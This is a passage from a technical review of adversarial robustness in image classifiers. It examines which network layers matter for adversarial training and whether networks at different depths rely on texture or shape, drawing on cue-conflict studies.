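Bakiskan and colleagues think the failures occur because the perturbation grows so much in the frozen layers that the later layers can't learn from their input. The training settings may also have contributed, since they were the same for every cut-off. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences between neighbouring cut-offs aren't reliable.

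### Why the loss favours the first layers more than accuracy does

Bakiskan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on cross-entropy loss. They noticed that adversarially training the first quarter of the residual network had no visible effect on accuracy, and argue that accuracy is a poor measure when it is close to zero. If a network gives the right class a probability of 49% on one image and 1% on another, both count as errors, but the second error is much worse.

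Measured by the loss, the first layers matter most. The average loss under attack was 38.1 for the ordinary network and 1.6 for the adversarially trained network. Keeping only the first convolution and stage 1 of the adversarially trained network, and retraining the rest on clean images, gave a loss of 19.8. These layers therefore account for half of the total reduction, and each further layer kept tends to reduce the loss by less.

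However, a loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of about three in a billion for the right class. The network still assigns almost all the probability to wrong classes, so an attacker who only wants an error still succeeds. The loss shows that the early layers weaken the attack's effect, but the accuracy shows that this is far from enough without the later layers.

Changing a single layer avoids some of these difficulties because accuracy stays well above zero. Bakiskan and colleagues reset one layer of the adversarially trained residual network at a time and retrained it on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 14.1% when the layer was the first convolution, 24.8% when it was the first convolution of stage 3, and 39.2% when it was the last convolution of stage 4. Retraining the first convolution on attacked images instead gave 48.1%, so the reset itself did not cause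 the large drop for that layer.

In the reverse experiment, adversarially retraining any single layer of the ordinary residual network left its accuracy under attack below 10%. Retraining one layer is therefore not enough to make an ordinary network robust, even though one unsuitable early layer can ruin a robust network.

### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

To explain why early layers matter, Bakiskan and colleagues measured the relative perturbation, which they call the perturbation-to-signal ratio, in both kinds of network. They calculated it after each convolution, using the Euclidean norm. The ratio grew rapidly in the ordinary network, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that a network must weaken perturbations early, before they can grow.

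Growth alone doesn't explain why the perturbation has to be weakened early. If ten layers each make a perturbation 1.5 times as large, it grows from 1 to about 58, and halving it at either the first or the last layer reduces the final size to about 29. Early weakening has an advantage only if a large perturbation is harder to remove than a small one. That is plausible, because a perturbation as large as the clean activations may hide the information that later layers need to correct it. The failed training runs fit this explanation but don't prove it.

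### Fragile filters in the first layer

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) looks for vulnerable filters within the first convolution of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The method has three steps:

1. Remove one filter at a time and measure the network's accuracy on clean images.
2. Call a filter "fragile" if removing it leaves accuracy below the average over all such removals, and "null" otherwise.
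3. Attack the images and compare the average change in the outputs of the fragile filters with that of the null filters.

In ResNet-50, 37% of the filters were fragile, and their outputs changed more than those of the null filters for about 89% of the images. In its results section, the paper reports these figures for handwritten digits after 10 rounds of training, but in its conclusion it reports them for CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, so it is unclear which experiment they come from.

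The attack used a single gradient step. PGD recomputes the gradient at each of several steps, so it might disturb a different set of filters. The single step was also fairly weak. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 75.9% to 58.9%.

Differences in weight size could explain the result more simply, because the comparison doesn't divide each change by the size of the filter's clean output. Filters with large weights tend to respond strongly to everything, so removing them would do more harm, and any disturbance would change their outputs more. The study also covers only the first layer, so it can't show whether that layer is more fragile than later ones.

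### Are the early layers the vulnerable ones?

Experiments by Bakiskan and colleagues give good reason to distinguish the layers that need retraining from the vulnerable layers. In two of their networks, the first convolution and stage 1 were trained on clean images and the later layers on attacked ones. Under attack, one network was 43.1% accurate and the other 0.2%. The later layers of the more accurate network had learned to work with those particular early layers, while those of the other network were already frozen when its early layers changed.

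The early layers learned from clean images in both cases, so their weakness can't explain the difference. Later layers can apparently compensate for a clean-trained stage 1 if they can adapt to it. Much of the damage from retraining early layers must therefore come from a mismatch with the layers that follow. The mismatch mainly affects attacked images, since the network with 0.2% accuracy under attack still classified 89.4% of clean images correctly.

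Layers have different numbers of weights, which complicates comparisons between them, but this can't be the reason that early layers matter on CIFAR-10. The first convolution of a standard ResNet-18, which has the same eight blocks, contains fewer than 10,000 weights, and the last contains about 2.4 million. Yet retraining the first on clean images lowered accuracy under attack by 34 points, compared with nine points for the last.

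Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the small size of the early modules is a limit on ImageNet. They might be right, but more recent evidence makes this less certain. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) retrained only the 5% of weights with the largest average gradients on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 then had 49.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 49.0% when they retrained every weight.

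A small share of the weights can therefore be enough if the right ones are chosen. In a vision transformer, retraining the selected 5% gave 44.4%, while retraining a random 5% gave 11.9%. But the method selects weights by their gradients, not their depth, so this result doesn't show that the early layers contain enough of the right ones. CIFAR-10 is also a much easier test than ImageNet.

The unfamiliar activations in the early layers are another reason to think that the damage begins there. They are compatible with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that most linear probes in ResNet-152 still predict the right class during an attack on the output, because activations can be abnormal in many ways that a linear probe doesn't detect.

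For example, suppose a layer has two activations. Clean dogs produce (1, 0), clean cars produce (−1, 0), and the probe uses only the sign of the first number. If an attack changes a dog's activations to (0.8, 3), they are unlike those of any clean image, but the probe still classifies the image as a dog. A later layer that subtracts the second number from the first gets −2.2 and classifies the image as a car. The error first appears at this later layer, even though the activations were already abnormal at the earlier one.

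In this example, retraining could fix the problem by teaching the early layer not to produce the 3 or the later layer to ignore it. Partial retraining shows which works better in practice, and on CIFAR-10 the better fix is usually in the first half of the network. It doesn't show that those layers are also the best ones to attack.

### Recent work on adversarial fine-tuning

Most recent studies that compare depths use transformers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced modules in the image encoder of CLIP, an image-and-text model, with those from an adversarially fine-tuned version, one after another starting from the input. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it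 to 80.7%, and replacing later modules added little.

This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results and gives the very first layers a larger role. Replacing the deeper modules also reduced clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on a flower dataset not used in fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the deep layers as they are.

The figures are convincing only if the attacks were recomputed for each mixed network, because a perturbation made for the original CLIP might not transfer. In the same paper, placing a mild blur in front of an otherwise unchanged CLIP raised its accuracy under attack on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. Such a large gain suggests that the attacks may have been too weak, because an attacker who accounted for the blur could use coarser patterns that pass through it.

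Nie and colleagues also built a training-free defence that combines the blur with a fixed output for the first attention module. Its average accuracy over 16 datasets was 39.2% under PGD but 48.4% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. This is another possible sign of gradient masking, which made Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence look stronger than it was.

Some methods treat the last layers as the safest to change. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes resetting and retraining the final layer on top of features that are already robust. Consistent with this, Bakiskan and colleagues' residual network kept 45.1% accuracy under attack when only its final linear layer was trained on clean images. *Lorica* (2025) trains a small gating network to choose which layers of a robust model to fine-tune on clean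 data, rather than assuming that any particular depth is safe.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a partly different result. After fine-tuning on heavily distorted images, the models' probability for the correct class overtook that of other models only in the middle to late layers. But the distortions were blur and random noise, which don't exploit a network's gradients, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to adversarial attacks. The improvement may also come from weights in earlier layers, since a change to an early layer can affect the predicted class several layers later.

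## What the depth pattern says about texture, edges and shape

The depth at which attacks work best might seem to reveal which features a network uses. The argument has three premises:

1. Early layers encode edges and textures, and late layers encode the shapes of objects.
2. Attacks do the most harm at a certain depth.
3. Attacks do the most harm through the features that the network relies on.

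Harm that peaks in early layers would mean the network classifies mainly by texture, while a peak in late layers would mean it classifies mainly by shape. This matters in practice because lighting, weather and motion blur can change how a surface looks while leaving the object's outline recognisable.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what is measured. Attacks on late layers do the most damage to the attacked network, attacks about three-quarters of the way through transfer best, and on small images mainly the early layers need retraining. Depending on the measure, the argument would therefore imply that the same network relies on shape, on something in between, or on texture.

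### What the stages of a ResNet encode

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each stage of ResNet-50 encodes texture and how much encodes shape, meaning an object's silhouette. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make pairs of images that share only shape (one photograph in two textures) or only texture (two photographs in the same texture). If a channel's activations on the two images are correlated across many pairs, the channel carries information about whatever the two images in each pair share. Islam and colleagues used these correlations to estimate what share of each layer's channels encodes shape and what share encodes texture.

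They also froze the network and trained small read-out modules on each stage. One module separated objects from the background, and another assigned a class to every pixel. The last two columns of the table give the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Texture share (%) | Shape share (%) | Outline read-out | Class read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
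| First convolution | 42.2 | 12.5 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 1 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 2 | 39.5 | 14.6 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 3 | 37.9 | 15.3 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 4 | 33.8 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The shares move in the direction the first premise predicts, but only slightly. Even in the last stage, the texture share is twice the shape share. The class read-out changes far more with depth, so late layers differ from early ones mainly in how easily a simple module can classify an object from them.

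The low values in the early layers are hard to interpret. BagNet-9 is a version of ResNet-50 in which each unit takes input from a patch of at most 9×9 pixels, too small to capture the outline of a whole object. Yet the same method assigns 13.5% of its last-stage channels to shape, more than in ResNet-50's first convolution. Much of the "shape" measured in early layers is therefore probably short pieces of contour. On the outline read-out, the last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 48.0, higher than the 44.7 for the trained network's first convolution.

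*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that information about both texture and shape is present late in ResNet-50. Linear probes on the last block's output identified the texture of a stylised image with 80.9% accuracy and its shape with 66.2%. Shape accuracy fell after the network averaged each channel over all positions.

Early layers also differ between architectures. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for sets of images that all strongly activate one unit but differ from each other as much as possible. The differences within a set show what the unit is insensitive to. In VGG-19, one unit responded to a dark grid whatever the position and orientation of its lines. Cadena and colleagues call such units texture detectors. Another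 unit was a shape detector. It responded only when a circular feature was in the lower half of its field of view, but the feature's size and colour could vary. Both kinds occurred in the same early and middle layers.

In ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues examined the layers up to the first block of stage 2 and found almost no texture detectors. Most units there tolerated small deformations of a pattern but not a shift in its position. This can be consistent with the 42% texture share that Islam and colleagues found in the first convolution. An edge filter responds only where there is an edge, so it isn't a texture detector in Cadena and colleagues' sense. But a striped surface makes the filter respond at many positions, so its channel as a whole carries information about texture.

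Several hidden-layer attacks target conv3-3 in VGG-16, and the VGG result also makes these attacks harder to interpret. The corresponding layer of VGG-19 contains both kinds of detector, so a successful attack on conv3-3 could work through either.

### How early features reach late layers

In a residual network, the identity path makes depth an even rougher guide to feature type. If we ignore the ReLU after each addition, applying the block equation repeatedly within a stage gives

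$$h_m = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + \cdots + F_{m-1}(h_{m-1})$$

The activations entering block m are those that entered block l plus everything the blocks in between have added. Suppose an edge in the image gives a channel an activation of 4 after the first block of stage 3, and each of the next five blocks adds 0.2. The activation at the end of the stage is then 5, and four-fifths of it is still the original response to the edge. An attack on this layer, which is three-quarters of the way through ResNet-50 or slightly later, may succeed mainly by disturbing a simple feature that an earlier block computed.

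The learned projection at the start of each stage interrupts this copying. When Islam and colleagues gave the read-out module all four stages instead of only the last, its outline score rose from 70.6 to 77.3, so the last stage evidently lacks some information that earlier stages contain.

Depth doesn't guarantee large-scale features either. BagNets have about as many layers as ResNet-50, but even their last layers see only small patches.

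### Disturbing a feature without relying on it

The third premise fails if the features easiest to disturb are not the ones that normally decide the class. Suppose a network scores "dog" as 3s + t, where s measures how dog-like the outline is and t how dog-like the fur is, and a positive score means "dog". For a typical dog, s and t are both 1, so shape contributes three of the four points. If the pixel budget lets an attacker lower s by 0.1 and t by 5, the score falls to −1.3. The attack works almost entirely through texture, although the network's ordinary decisions rest mainly on shape.

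Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such a gap in real networks. They attacked the outputs of ten ImageNet classifiers, including three residual networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One attack was essentially PGD without the random start. The other was an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the network's output probabilities and repeatedly mutates and recombines images to raise the probability of a target class.

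To measure texture, Chitic and colleagues used BagNet-17, which classifies images from patches of 17×17 pixels. Images that fooled ResNet-50 lowered BagNet-17's probability for the original class by an average of 0.22 with the gradient attack and 0.15 with the evolutionary one. The target class gained at most about 0.001, so the attacks damaged the original texture but added hardly any of the target's. Images that fooled BagNet-17 lowered ResNet-50's probability for the original class by only 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. They conclude that changing the texture is not enough to fool ResNet-50, and that the change may be a side effect of the attacks. They state this more firmly in their abstract than in their discussion.

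A weakness of this comparison is that perturbations rarely transferred between any of the ten main networks, with error rates below 10% for both attacks. So images made to fool BagNet-17 might fail to fool ResNet-50 whether or not ResNet-50 relies on texture.

In another test, which doesn't depend on transfer, they cut the perturbed images into square patches, shuffled the patches and showed the result to the attacked network. After the gradient attack, the network still predicted the target class for 41.8% of images with 112-pixel-wide patches, 14.1% with 56-pixel patches and 0.3% with 32-pixel patches. If the attack had worked by adding the target's fine texture, more of its effect should have survived in the smaller patches. This is only moderate evidence, because the networks recognised just 18% of clean images when their 32-pixel patches were shuffled.

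Chitic and colleagues also examined the activations just before the final linear layer. In ResNet-50, the gradient attack raised 73% of the units that count towards the target class. Of the units that count towards the original class, it lowered 54% and raised 46%. The attack thus mainly added evidence for the wrong class and left much of the evidence for the right class in place, so finding what the perturbation changed would not reveal why the network had classified the clean image correctly.

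In the convolutional layers, their measure of activation changes gave the same results for adversarial and random noise, even though random noise of that size barely affects the predictions. A more sensitive measure might distinguish the two kinds of noise. All of these attacks targeted the output, so a hidden-layer attack might change texture differently.

### Cue conflict and its critics

To find out what a network relies on, researchers can change the cues in an image directly instead of inferring reliance from attacks. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. The test has 1,280 images from 16 broad categories. The shape bias is

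$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where n_s is the number of images that the network labels by shape and n_t the number that it labels by texture. Images that get any other label don't count.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran this test on standard networks in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. Answers matched the shape in 22.2% of these decisions for ResNet-50 and 26.4% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* found that shape could be read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy, and texture with 65.6%. A layer can therefore encode shape well even when the network's answers mostly follow texture.

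Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual conclusion from cue-conflict experiments. They object that the transferred "texture" includes colours and pieces of contour, and that its signal is stronger because it covers the background as well as the object. They also argue that human participants may have favoured shape because the answer buttons showed silhouettes.

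Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the pieces to remove global shape, do the same with a 6×6 grid to remove local shape, smooth surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges, or remove colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

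| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

ResNet-50 depends heavily on local shape, though much less after modern training, and loses at most about a fifth of its accuracy when texture is smoothed. But the alterations aren't equally strong, since by Burgert and colleagues' measures smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might narrow the gap, but it would also damage edges. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour, which supports their conclusion.

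*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections. People who tried to name the textures in cue-conflict images often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shape bias also does not measure how well a network uses either cue, since a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same value as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

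Their benchmark, published in March 2026, presents shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all its classes. A correct label ranked second scores 0.5, and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For ResNet-50, it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

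A value of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to the two cues, but this balance depends on the categories used. A harder set of shapes would raise the measured texture preference without any change in the network. The benchmark also doesn't force a choice between cues, so a network could recognise both equally well and still rely on texture when they conflict.

The three tests may disagree partly because they classify the same features differently. On a 224-pixel image, a 6×6 grid makes patches about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up any eye or wheel wider than that. Burgert and colleagues call such parts local shape, but style transfer can copy fragments of them into the new image, where they are counted as "texture". The researchers suggest that reliance on local shape, rather than texture, explains the original cue-conflict results. If so, ResNet-50 relies largely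 on features of intermediate size, which the contrast between early textures and late shapes leaves out.

### Shape preference in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training offers another check on the argument, because it changes both a network's robustness and its behaviour on these tests. Chen and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 chose the shape in 70.4% of its cue-conflict decisions, compared with 22.2% for the standard network. They then took photographs that both networks classified correctly and altered them. Accuracy on the altered images was as follows, in per cent:

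| Alteration | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches shuffled | 58.0 | 34.5 |
| Texture replaced by style transfer | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Reduced to black and white shapes | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Reduced to silhouettes | 4.0 | 22.3 |

The adversarially trained network did better on images without texture and worse on images without shape. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) also reports that an adversarially trained model was more accurate on stylised images.

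Chen and colleagues labelled each channel with the concept whose image regions it matched best. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had more channels for colours and textures and fewer for objects and their parts. Across the three architectures they studied, the increases were often larger in later layers. An adversarially trained network can therefore prefer shape even though its late layers contain more texture detectors than before, so the features in a layer are not a reliable guide to the features behind a decision.

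One reason is that a "texture" channel can help a network recognise shapes. Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero in AlexNet and counted how many cue-conflict decisions changed. Removing a channel labelled "spiralled" changed 18 decisions based on shape and 22 based on texture. The channel seemed to help the network recognise the round shapes of clocks and car wheels. On average, removing a texture channel from the standard AlexNet affected almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions, while in the adversarially trained version the two effects were about equal.

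Their results also fit Bakiskan and colleagues' view that a network must weaken perturbations early. In AlexNet, adversarial training made the first layer's filters smoother, and these filters removed most of the random noise added to the images. Early layers could weaken perturbations in this way whatever features the network uses to recognise objects. This is less clear for ResNet-50, whose filters were on average slightly less smooth after adversarial training.

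Not every test shows a stronger preference for shape after adversarial training. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 with a standard one. Tests with cue-conflict images showed a significant shift towards shape, but their own benchmark showed no significant shift in either direction (p = 0.489). Sensitivity to the two cues didn't increase either. However, they had assumed that adversarial training shouldn't affect the preference and treated the lack of a significant shift as support for the benchmark, so it is not an independent finding. The main comparison by Burgert and colleagues covers 12 networks, none adversarially trained.

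*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. The two images in each test pair contain the same 16 patches, arranged as, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both, so local texture alone isn't enough. Stronger adversarial training raised the shape bias on cue-conflict images but left this score unchanged.

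Adversarial training thus seems to make networks rely more on outlines, including silhouettes, without making them better at combining parts into a whole. Calling both abilities "shape" makes the results look more contradictory than they are.

### Linking targeted depth to feature type

A better test of the argument would vary the targeted layer and the available cues separately. Each experiment above covers only part of this. Chen and colleagues connected individual channels to shape and texture decisions, but did it by editing activations directly. Chitic and colleagues perturbed the pixels, but targeted only the output.

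One possible experiment repeats a layer sweep on altered images:

1. Choose images that the network classifies correctly in three versions: the original, one with smoothed texture and one with shuffled patches.
2. Attack each version at every block, using the same pixel budget and number of steps.
3. For each block, compare the success rates on the three versions.

If attacks on early layers work through texture, smoothing the images should reduce their success more than that of attacks on late layers. Suppose attacks on stage 1 fool the network on 60% of the original images and 30% of the smoothed ones, while attacks on stage 4 fool it on 90% and 85%. The early attacks would then depend much more on texture than the late ones. Equal reductions at every depth would be evidence against a link between depth and feature type.

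If an image is smoothed before the attack, the attacker could add new texture to it and undo the smoothing. The smoothing filter should therefore be applied after the perturbation, with the attack's gradient passing through the filter. Altered images also tend to be closer to being misclassified, which makes the network easier to fool at any depth. It is therefore more useful to compare the effect of smoothing across layers than to look at the success rate at a single layer.

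Another design keeps depth fixed and changes the feature type. An experimenter could train two linear probes on the same layer's activations for stylised images, one to predict shape and the other texture, and attack each probe with the same budget. If fooling the texture probe changed the network's final prediction more often than fooling the shape probe, this would suggest that later layers depend more on that layer's texture information than on its shape information. The probes should use only channel averages, like those of Yu and colleagues, so that fooling them is more likely to affect later blocks.
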